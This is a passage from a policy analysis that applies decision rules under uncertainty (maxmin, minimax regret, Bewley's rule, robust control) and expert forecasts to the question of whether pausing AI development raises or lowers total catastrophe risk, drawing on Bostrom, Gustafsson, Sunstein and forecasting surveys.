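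Maxmin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret satisfy column duplication, while leximin and equal weighting violate it. Milnor derived equal weighting from a different axiom about columns, under which adding the same amount to every policy's value in one scenario must not change the choice. Maxmin violates this axiom. Subtracting 60 from both policies in the "AI is safe" column of the two-scenario table leaves 40 for proceeding and 0 for pausing. Proceeding is still 40 better in that scenario, but the worst-case value of pausing has dropped to 0, so maxmin no longer ranks pausing above proceeding.

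It would be convenient to find a rule that passes every test. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proved that none can, in a sharper form of the inconsistency that came up with Hurwicz's argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, needs only three policies:

1. Policy A is worth 2 and 1 in two scenarios, and policy B is worth 1 and 2. With no probabilities to go on, they rank level.
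2. Split the second scenario. A is now worth 2, 1, 1 and B is worth 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, they are still level.
3. Add policy C, worth 2, 2, 1. It has the same values as B with the first and third exchanged, so B and C are level, and therefore A and C are too.
4. But C is better than A in the second scenario and equal to it in the others, so C should rank higher.

To escape the contradiction, the analyst must give up one of five assumptions: that splitting a scenario makes no difference, that exchanging two scenarios makes no difference, that adding a third policy cannot change how two others rank, that rankings are transitive, and that a policy ranks higher if it does better in some scenario and worse in none. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule is sensitive to splitting, so this is not a special fault of equal weighting.

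The table below sets out what can change the ranking of two policies under each rule.

| Rule | Adding a danger that affects both policies equally | Splitting a scenario | Adding a third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Yes | No | No |
| Hurwicz rule | Yes | No | No |
| Leximin | No | Yes | No |
| Equal weighting | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | No | Yes |

For an analysis of AI policy, minimax regret has the least troublesome weakness, because an analyst can list the serious policy options more easily than every danger or every way to describe one. Still, adding a policy can change the rule's ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a third policy that would turn unsafe AI into safe AI, making it worth 100 in the second scenario. The largest regret for proceeding then rises from 60 to 100, the same as for pausing, so the rule no longer favors proceeding over pausing.

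To prevent arbitrary splitting, Gustafsson considers treating two scenarios as different only if some possible option would have different results in them. Misaligned goals and goals that people cannot correct later would then probably count as two scenarios, since a safety technique might fix one and not the other. He admits that almost any split would pass this test, so the number of scenarios would probably become very large.

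### Sunstein's objections to maximin

So far the wider list has only caused problems for the rules, but there is still reason to accept it, because the dangers a narrower list leaves out may be real. Sunstein warns that precautions can create new risks, which is a direct argument for adding scenarios in which a pause ends badly, but he makes the point only briefly and spends more of his essay on costs and lost benefits.

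He partly accepts four objections to maximin. The first is that the rule is trivial, because it is obviously right only when safety costs almost nothing. He replies that real disputes are seldom like that, and that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The second, long made by economists, is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. He rejects this objection under true uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to weigh, but thinks it has force when the probability has known limits, for example when the chance of disaster is known to be below 0.05%.

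Some economists also hold that true uncertainty doesn't exist, since people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't show the dogs know the odds. He gives most weight to the last objection, that pure uncertainty is rare and regulators can usually put some limits on a probability. He still thinks such exotic cases arise and that people are living with some of them.

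Sunstein recommends maximin mainly where one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's and following the rule gives up little. Suppose one option has a best result of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. Whether that is wise depends on whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or catastrophic, and on how much better 15 is than 10. In the two-scenario table, the worst cases are far apart, at 0 and 60, though the pause gives up 40. In the four-scenario table, the worst cases are equal, so the reason for using maximin disappears. When two options have roughly equal downsides, Sunstein would choose one with an immeasurably better upside. That points towards proceeding here, although 100 is not immeasurably better than 60.

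Sunstein also considers a society that follows maximin for many dangers at once. It faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and an equal number of lesser but still extremely bad hazards whose probabilities range from 1% to 90%. Removing any one of these dangers is expensive. He argues that the society would spend so much on the first catastrophe or two that it might have nothing left for the hazards that were 90% likely.

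This is a good objection to taking the catastrophes one at a time, each with its own narrow list. But maxmin has a different problem when all of them are in a single table. Removing one catastrophe out of twenty leaves nineteen, so the worst case is no better and the rule gives no reason to spend anything. A society that could not afford to remove all twenty would have no guidance about which to remove first.

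### Bostrom's surgery and Jones's dilemma

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most direct recent case that a pause isn't a safe baseline. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps several months to live, with a small and rising chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but gives the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. For humanity, he says, the untreated condition is a world where 170,000 people die every day and dangers from other technologies seem likely to grow.

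His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if:

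(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and he sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulation theory, aliens and the moral status of digital minds. The figure of 1,400 years is also an assumption about what medicine could achieve. If success raised the years people have left from 40 to only 60, the same formula would give a threshold of 33%. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, then under his formulas, launching now is better than never launching only if x is below about 44%.

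On the scale used in this report's tables, where safe AI is worth 100, the paused world is worth about 3 under Bostrom's undiscounted figures and 99.7 under Growiec and Prettner's preferred settings. Much of the gap arises because Growiec and Prettner assume a pause preserves an endless future of steady growth, while Bostrom assumes it preserves 40 more years of life for each person now alive.

Bostrom's model also adds a different kind of danger from those in the four-scenario table. Its main danger of waiting is ordinary death from age and disease, and dangers to civilization hardly affect the result. Adding a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent raises his threshold only from 97.1% to 97.3%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a yearly danger one-tenth as large doubled the acceptable risk. Someone who rejects Bostrom's view of ageing, or thinks the survival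 of later generations matters more, cannot use the 97% figure as evidence about pandemics or war.

When Bostrom allows the launch to wait, the AI hazard falls as safety work progresses, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the hazard. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the hazard has fallen to:

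(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work reduces the hazard by 10% a year, this cutoff is about 19%. A developer who starts at a hazard of 50% should wait about nine years, and one who starts at 5% should launch at once. If safety work halves the hazard every year, the cutoff is about 3.4%, and a developer who starts at 50% should wait about four years. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, which also favours an early launch unless the hazard is so high that it is best never to launch.

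He then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test it. He therefore often finds it best to move quickly towards that capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He doesn't claim that this settles policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire in many ways.

The economist Charles Jones reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts a much higher total risk. Earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall suggests this is because extra consumption adds less and less to people's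 welfare as they grow richer, while another year of life keeps its value. A planner who would refuse to risk extinction for greater wealth may therefore accept that risk for longer lives.

Bostrom and Jones both maximize expected value rather than using maxmin. Their arguments give reasons to count what people lose by waiting, but those reasons lead to very different advice under maxmin. A heart patient who follows maxmin and considers only what could go wrong during surgery will refuse the operation, even if it is almost certain to succeed. If the patient also considers a fatal heart attack at home tonight, the two worst cases are practically the same, so maxmin doesn't favor either choice. To decide, the patient would ask the surgeon how likely each death is.

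## Giving the worst cases probability limits

Setting an upper limit on the probability of each catastrophe can break maxmin's tie at zero. Someone confident that the AI hazard is at most 20% knows that proceeding leaves at least an 80% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and can look for the equivalent figure for pausing. Maxmin expected utility works this way, ranking policies by their lowest expected value across a set of probability assignments. If survival counts as 1 and the end of civilization as 0, a policy's lowest expected value is its lowest probability of survival. The policies tie at zero again only if the evidence is compatible with certain catastrophe under both.

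### Why anyone would use a set of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but the number of each is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because anyone who is indifferent between the colours in urn B must think black has a 50% chance, which would make the two urns equally good.

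A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose people think the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%. The lowest expected winnings from a bet on either colour in urn B are then $30, compared with $50 for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person follows this rule exactly when their preferences meet a list of conditions, most of them standard. One of the less familiar conditions is that the ranking of two options never reverses when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with the same certain result. Another, aversion to uncertainty, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour in urn B has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

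The theorem recovers the set of probabilities from a person's preferences. An analyst can't use it to determine which set the evidence on AI supports, and the policy advice depends on which set the analyst chooses.

### A ten-year pause

The pause in the earlier tables was permanent. Most real proposals are for a temporary pause, after which developers build the AI, so people have to survive both the pause and the launch. The background hazard is the probability of a civilizational catastrophe from causes other than AI over a stated period. The probability of survival is the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that the AI turns out safe.

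If all the hazards can be at their upper limits together, each policy's lowest probability of survival uses those limits, and the pause wins if:

(1 − background hazard while pausing) × (1 − AI hazard after the pause) > (1 − background hazard while proceeding) × (1 − AI hazard now)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years of safety work would cut the upper limit on the AI hazard from 20% to 12%. With no background hazard, the lowest probability of survival is 88% for pausing and 80% for proceeding, so the rule favours pausing.

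Now suppose there is a background hazard that safe AI would remove at once. Only the pause is exposed to it, and the pause still wins if:

(1 − background hazard) × 0.88 > 0.80

The background hazard over the decade must therefore be below 1 − 0.80/0.88, or about 9.1%. That is about 0.95% a year if the hazard is spread evenly over the ten years.

| Background hazard while pausing | Chance of avoiding it for ten years | Lowest survival if pausing | Lowest survival if proceeding | Choice |
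|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.880 | 0.800 | Pause |
| 0.2% a year | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.800 | Pause |
| 0.95% a year | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.800 | Tie |
| 1.5% a year | 0.860 | 0.757 | 0.800 | Proceed |

Unlike maxmin, this rule gives a remote danger little influence. A pandemic with at most a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization lowers the pause's value by less than one in a million.

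Dangers that neither policy affects also no longer change the ranking here. If the background hazard is 1.5% a year under both policies, the same factor of 0.860 cancels from both sides of the inequality. The lowest survival probability is 0.757 for pausing and 0.688 for proceeding, so the rule favors pausing, as it does under a narrow framing. The analyst needs to know only how much background hazard the pause adds. If advanced AI would halve the 1.5% yearly hazard instead of removing it, the lowest survival probability for proceeding would be 0.742, and the rule would still favor pausing.

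The switching point also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the upper limit on the AI hazard were 5% now and 3% after the pause, which is the same proportional cut, pausing would become the worse choice once it added a 2.1% risk from other dangers over the decade, or about 0.2% a year. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore need a much more exact estimate of the other dangers than people who think it is very dangerous.

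### When the worst hazards cannot occur together

The inequality pairs the highest background hazard with the highest AI hazard. Gilboa and Schmeidler combine independent sets of beliefs this way, matching every belief about one subject with every belief about the other. This pairing is also reasonable if the two hazards have a common cause, such as weak governments that would handle both pandemics and AI badly.

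But some causes raise one hazard and lower the other. Suppose nobody knows how strictly governments would enforce a pause. Strict enforcement would stop all cheating and give safety researchers the full ten years, which would cut the later AI hazard to 2%. It would also bring the great powers closer to war, raising the background hazard to 14% over the decade. Weak enforcement would provoke nobody, so the background hazard would be 0, but secret projects would waste much of the pause and leave an AI hazard of 12%.

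The probability of surviving the pause is 0.843 (0.86 × 0.98) with strict enforcement and 0.88 with weak enforcement. The lower figure is above the 0.80 for proceeding, so pausing has the better worst case. An analyst who knew only the upper limits of 14% and 12% would have multiplied 0.86 by 0.88, got 0.757 and chosen to proceed.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, points out that when there are more than two scenarios, upper and lower probabilities may not determine what a person prefers, because the shape of the whole set of beliefs also matters. Here the practical remedy is to ask experts how likely civilization is to survive under each policy, taking all the dangers together, instead of asking about each danger separately and multiplying the worst answers.

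### A different worst belief for each policy

Suppose the analyst consults an AI researcher and an epidemiologist and cannot rule out either one's view:

| | AI researcher | Epidemiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Background hazard over a ten-year pause | 2% | 14% |
| AI hazard now | 20% | 5% |
| AI hazard after the pause | 12% | 3% |
| Survival if pausing | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Survival if proceeding | 0.800 | 0.950 |

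The lowest value for pausing is the epidemiologist's 0.834, and the lowest value for proceeding is the AI researcher's 0.800. Maxmin expected utility therefore favours the pause, although neither expert believes both numbers. The AI researcher thinks pausing raises the chance of survival by 6 percentage points, and the epidemiologist thinks it reduces that chance by almost 12. If the analyst gave their views equal weight, proceeding would have the higher value, at 0.875 compared with 0.848 for pausing.

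Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, suggest reading the precautionary principle as judging a policy by the opinion of the expert who is most pessimistic about it. In this example, the expert who is most pessimistic about pausing is also the most optimistic about proceeding.

Because of its aversion to uncertainty, the rule also recommends deciding by lottery, which few people would want a government to do. If a government held a lottery with an 84% chance of pausing, both experts would put the probability of survival at about 0.85, which is better than the lowest value of either policy.

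Because the two policies have different worst beliefs, the earlier result about dangers that neither policy affects is also weaker. Suppose the epidemiologist adds a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would happen under either policy, and the AI researcher gives it no chance at all. The epidemiologist's figures fall to 0.792 for pausing and 0.903 for proceeding. The lowest value for pausing is now below the unchanged 0.800 for proceeding, so the rule switches to proceeding. Such dangers are sure to cancel when the analyst combines every view of them with every view of the other dangers, but they may not cancel when each expert's views must be kept together.

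Bewley's rule avoids this by comparing the policies under one belief at a time. It ranks policy a above policy b only if a has the higher expected value under every belief in the set:

Σ P(s) · u(a, s) > Σ P(s) · u(b, s) for every P in C

A hazard that multiplies the chance of survival under both policies by the same factor cannot affect any of these comparisons. The drawback is that many pairs of policies have no ranking because, as Bastianello and colleagues put it, every expert has a veto. Here the AI researcher vetoes proceeding and the epidemiologist vetoes pausing. If the epidemiologist lowered their estimate of the background hazard from 14% to 1%, both experts would favour the pause.

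When the experts disagree, Bewley adds an assumption of inertia: people keep to their existing plan unless they prefer an alternative under every belief. He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. Inertia prevents people from repeatedly switching among options they cannot rank.

For AI, inertia makes the choice of status quo decisive. If the existing plan is for companies to keep developing more capable models, a pause needs the support of both experts and doesn't get it. If a pause is already in force, it continues, because ending it needs the same support. The status quo could also be a world without superintelligence, in which case developers who want to change it must persuade everyone. Bewley's theory gives some support to the first description, since its starting point is usually the plan people had before a new option appeared. But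 governments and companies have different plans, and the theory has no rule for deciding whose should count.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* combines the two rules in one theory that uses a single set of beliefs. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every belief, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. The two standards cannot contradict each other. If pausing beats proceeding under every belief, it does so under the belief that is worst for pausing, so proceeding's lowest expected value must be lower than pausing's. An analyst can therefore start with Bewley's rule and report separately any recommendation that depends on comparing one expert's worst case with another's.

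### Setting the limits

Analysts can also build the set of beliefs from a single reference model, their best guess at the probabilities, by allowing for errors in it. One method is to mix in a share ε of an arbitrary belief. The set then contains every assignment of the form (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is the reference model and Q can be anything. A policy's lowest expected value is:

(1 − ε) · Σ P₀(s) · u(a, s) + ε · min over s of u(a, s)

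One method takes a weighted average of expected utility and the worst-case value that maxmin uses. Suppose the worst case gets a weight of 10%, and the reference model gives an AI hazard of 11.1% now and 2.2% after the pause, with no background hazard. Both policies can end in catastrophe, so the worst case is worth 0 for each. Proceeding is then worth 0.9 × 0.889, or 0.80, and pausing 0.9 × 0.978, or 0.88, as in the original example. When the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe, this mixing can never change the reference model's ranking, because it lowers both values by the same proportion.

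The worst-case rule favors proceeding if the analyst applies the 10% share to each danger separately. The upper limit on the background hazard then rises from 0 to 10%, just above the switching point of 9.1%, and the pause's lowest survival probability falls to 0.9 × 0.88, or 0.792. The advice therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the reference model as 10% unreliable as a whole or in each of its parts.

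The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted another method from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is slightly wrong. Instead of a hard limit, they impose a penalty on beliefs that differ from the reference model. A policy's value is:

min over P of { Σ P(s) · u(a, s) + κ · Σ P(s) · ln[P(s) / P₀(s)] }

The second sum is the relative entropy between P and P₀. It is 0 when they are the same and grows as they diverge. The analyst chooses κ, and a smaller κ makes the rule more cautious because it reduces the penalty on extreme beliefs.

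The belief that minimizes the expression is each reference probability multiplied by exp(−u/κ), rescaled so that the results add up to 1. At a κ of about 1.44, this doubles the odds of catastrophe. An AI hazard of 11.1% has odds of 1 to 8, which become 1 to 4, or 20%. A hazard of 2.2% rises only to 4.3%, whereas mixing in a 10% share raised it to 12%. Safety work that makes a small hazard even smaller therefore counts for more under the entropy method than it does under mixing. But the entropy method also leaves the reference model's ranking unchanged if survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes and the analyst applies the penalty to the whole problem at once.

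Relative entropy limits and mixing differ most in how they treat scenarios to which the reference model gives zero probability. Any belief that gives such a scenario a positive probability has infinite relative entropy, so under a relative entropy limit the scenario never counts, however terrible it is. Under mixing, the arbitrary belief can put all its weight on that scenario.

In the two-scenario table, the permanent pause is worth 60. Suppose the reference AI hazard is 35% and the mixed-in share is 10%. Proceeding is then worth 0.9 × 65, or 58.5, so the pause ranks higher. If the analyst also lists a pandemic that would end civilization during the pause, but gives it a reference probability of zero, the pause's value falls to 0.9 × 60, or 54, and proceeding ranks higher. Under the entropy penalty, listing the pandemic would change nothing.

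Analysts who use mixing still have to justify each scenario they list, and those who use the entropy penalty have to justify each zero probability they assign. Bewley's main theorem requires every belief in the set to give every listed scenario a positive probability, so anyone who thinks a scenario is impossible has to leave it off the list.

### How long to wait

A ten-year pause may be worse than none even though a shorter one would be better. In 2021 Binder published a simple model of when to launch superintelligence if waiting makes it safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers. By Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

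To derive this, let b be the yearly background hazard and h(t) the AI hazard if the launch takes place at time t. Let S(t) be the probability that civilization lasts until then, which shrinks at the rate b. A successful launch ends the background hazard, so the probability of a good outcome is:

W(t) = S(t) · [1 − h(t)]

The rate at which this changes with further waiting is:

W′(t) = S(t) · { −h′(t) − b · [1 − h(t)] }

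Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expression in the curly brackets is positive:

−h′(t) > b · [1 − h(t)]

The left side is how fast the AI hazard is falling. The right side is the background hazard multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed, because a background catastrophe prevents a good future only if the AI would have been safe. Dividing both sides by 1 − h(t) gives Bostrom's version, in which "safety improvement" means growth in the probability that the launch succeeds.

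If safety work reduces the AI hazard by a constant proportion r each year, the best time to launch is when the hazard has fallen to:

b / (b + r)

This is Bostrom's cutoff with the death rate after a successful launch set to zero. But his b is the yearly chance that an individual dies, about 2.5%, while Binder's is the chance that civilization ends. This difference is the main reason Bostrom accepts much higher AI risks.

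In the running example, the AI hazard falls from 20% to 12% in ten years, or about 5.1% a year. If it continues to fall at that rate, the best waiting times are:

| Background hazard | AI hazard at which to launch | Best waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 3.8% | About 33 years |
| 0.95% a year | 15.7% | Just under 5 years |
| 1.5% a year | 23%, above the current 20% | None |

At a background hazard of 0.95% a year, a ten-year pause and no pause both give a survival probability of 0.80, but a pause of just under five years gives 0.806. Some pause is better than none as long as the background hazard is below about 1.3% a year. But the condition covers only the next short delay. If safety research is about to become much faster, a long pause may be worthwhile even when pausing for just the next month is not.

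Nobody knows how fast the AI hazard would fall, so for a given starting hazard, someone using worst-case reasoning has to assume the slowest progress the evidence allows. As r approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 100%, and the advice is to launch at once if there is any background hazard. Pessimism about safety research therefore counts against a pause, as it usually did in Bostrom's model.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how productive safety research must be for a regulator to guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard from AI and a 12-month limit on the delay to any stage of development. His numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, this would take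 at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the permitted delay extends the time available to 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed. If the regulator cannot rule out a lower figure, no policy can guarantee both limits.

Gan also describes a policy that would keep them if productivity were at least 69% of the assumed level. The company uses all its computing power for safety for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power has grown by then, the schedule needs a much smaller share of it, and the rest can still support safety work. At that minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in his main full-speed scenario.

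He restates Binder's condition for a single month. A month's delay is worthwhile if the proportion by which that month's research reduces later hazards, multiplied by the total hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard during the delay. In his model, delay is hazardous because the current AI systems remain in use. At the start of the 18 months, this hazard is tiny, and a month's delay removes far more hazard than it adds. After about month 16, delay adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system is already very dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

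Gan's model leaves out pandemics and wars, but a constant outside hazard that ends when development is complete is easy to add. On his figures, a month's delay at the start reduces the total hazard by 0.117, so the outside danger would have to exceed about 11% a month to make that delay a mistake. In the ten-year example, an outside danger of less than 1% a year was enough to make pausing the worse choice. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about AI. Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and safety research that removes about 8% of later hazard every month, while the ten-year example has an AI hazard of at most 20% that falls by about 5% a year.

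## Estimating whether slower AI raises other dangers

Slowing AI raises other dangers only if advanced AI would have reduced them. The wide framing, which counts these dangers, changes the advice only when the background hazard they pose differs between pausing and going ahead, since equal hazards cancel out. Advanced AI cannot remove more danger than exists, so losing its help during a pause can add at most the whole background hazard. AI could also make the other dangers worse, in which case going ahead would raise both the background hazard and the hazard from AI itself.

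### How large the other dangers are

Nature contributes very little to the risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate, based on the record of past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the risk from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a ten-year pause, the risk is less than 1 in 87,000. Nearly all the rest must come from things people do or build, and nobody has a comparable record for those.

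The estimates for human-made dangers are therefore judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the following century at about one in six. Roughly 10 percentage points of that came from AI, which leaves about 7 for everything else.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely two kinds of disaster were by 2100. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even a nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction in this sense. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and 6% of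 extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

To compare these totals with a yearly threshold, an analyst can spread a probability p evenly over n years:

Yearly rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

| Estimate | Total | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, 100 years | About 7% | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from any cause, 2023 to 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
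| Experts, extinction from any cause, 2023 to 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe from any cause, 2023 to 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Experts, catastrophe from any cause, 2023 to 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |

All five rates are well below 0.95% a year, the rate at which the ten-year pause in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile, even though four of them include risk from AI and two count disasters that most people would survive. For someone who thinks AI is fairly safe, the pause stops being worthwhile at a lower rate, about 0.2% a year in the milder version of that example. Only the experts' catastrophe figure is higher than that.

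These are median estimates, however, and a worst-case rule requires upper limits. The tournament's forecasters disagreed enormously. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that, leaving out seven people, the 5th and 95th percentiles of their estimates for extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's extinction forecasts into yearly rates, with a geometric mean of 0.0136% for all causes and 0.0055% for AI, which leaves about 0.008% a year for other causes. But averaging the forecasts discards the pessimistic views that a worst-case rule is meant to account for.

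An analyst also can't easily use the forecasters' track records to decide which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 38 of their shorter-term forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. In any case, doing well on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction by 2100.

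Estimates of the AI hazard depend heavily on who answers the survey. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that their mean answer was 16.2%, far above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. Before a Harvard event more than two years later, audience members answered a slightly different version of the question, and their mean was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who attend such events are likely to be more worried than average.

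### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI

The estimates so far give only the size of the hazards. A newer survey comes closer to showing how much they depend on the pace of AI. The institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about catastrophes, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

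The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The experts also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, which lets us check the assumption of a constant yearly rate. The rates below cover the period from mid-2026 to the end of each year named.

| Period | Yearly rate with slow AI progress | Yearly rate with rapid AI progress |
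|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

A single average for the rapid scenario would be 0.14% a year, which is too low for the decades when a pause would happen and too high for the second half of the century. The older totals probably have the same problem, but readers can't check this unless those forecasts are broken down by date.

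For the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. For the slow scenario, the institute published no total, but it reported that the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves about 4.7% for other causes.

By this estimate, the other dangers are about the same size in both scenarios. If experts expected advanced AI to protect people from pandemics and wars, these dangers should be much smaller with rapid progress. The overall chance of catastrophe is more than twice as high with rapid progress, so the slow scenario is still better when every danger is counted.

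The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, and no single forecaster may hold all of the median views. The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate. Whether a pandemic is classed as an AI catastrophe changes the estimated risk from other dangers but not the total risk.

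A slow scenario also differs from a pause. It describes how capable AI is in 2030, whatever the reason, and progress could speed up afterwards. A government that enforced a pause might face dangers that the scenario leaves out, such as conflict over enforcement or rival developers who continue in secret.

The panel's forecasts are also highly uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A set of probabilities containing only the experts' best guesses would therefore be too narrow.

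### Evidence that AI lowers other dangers

Some of the benefits are already measurable. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities built a tool that uses a large language model to forecast the spread of infectious disease. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting* (2025) reports that the tool outperformed the best existing methods. Better forecasts could help contain an outbreak if officials act on them in time.

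But this tool already exists, and a pause in frontier development would not take it away. Researchers could also still use current models to design vaccines and to find and fix software flaws. A pause would give up only the extra protection that more capable models would add. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare successive generations of models on the same protective task, then work out how much each improvement reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

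The panel's next survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about benefits. In 2023, about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecasts 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of any near-term fall, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

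A difference of over a million deaths a year is a strong reason to value progress, but preventing those deaths is a different benefit from preventing the end of civilization. It should be counted in the value of the paused world, which the earlier tables set at 60, not in the background hazard.

The same experts expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Bostrom's simplest model assumed a far larger gain, from 40 remaining years to 1,400, so under his formula, an immediate launch was justified at any AI hazard below 97%. If rapid AI added only ten years to the 40, the hazard would have to be below 20%.

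Larger claims about safety concern systems that do not exist yet. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and advise on the consequences of major decisions. These abilities would remove most of the background hazard, but no test of today's models can show that a future one would have them or that governments would take its advice.

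### Evidence that AI raises other dangers

Biological weapons are the clearest case in which AI might increase an existing danger. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized laboratory trial published in February 2026. Some of the 153 novices had access to AI models from mid-2025, while the others used ordinary internet resources. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a series of laboratory tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

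The groups were roughly equal in size, so those percentages are about four people against five. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial therefore shows no sign that those models greatly help novices, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, or how much the stronger models of late 2026 help anyone.

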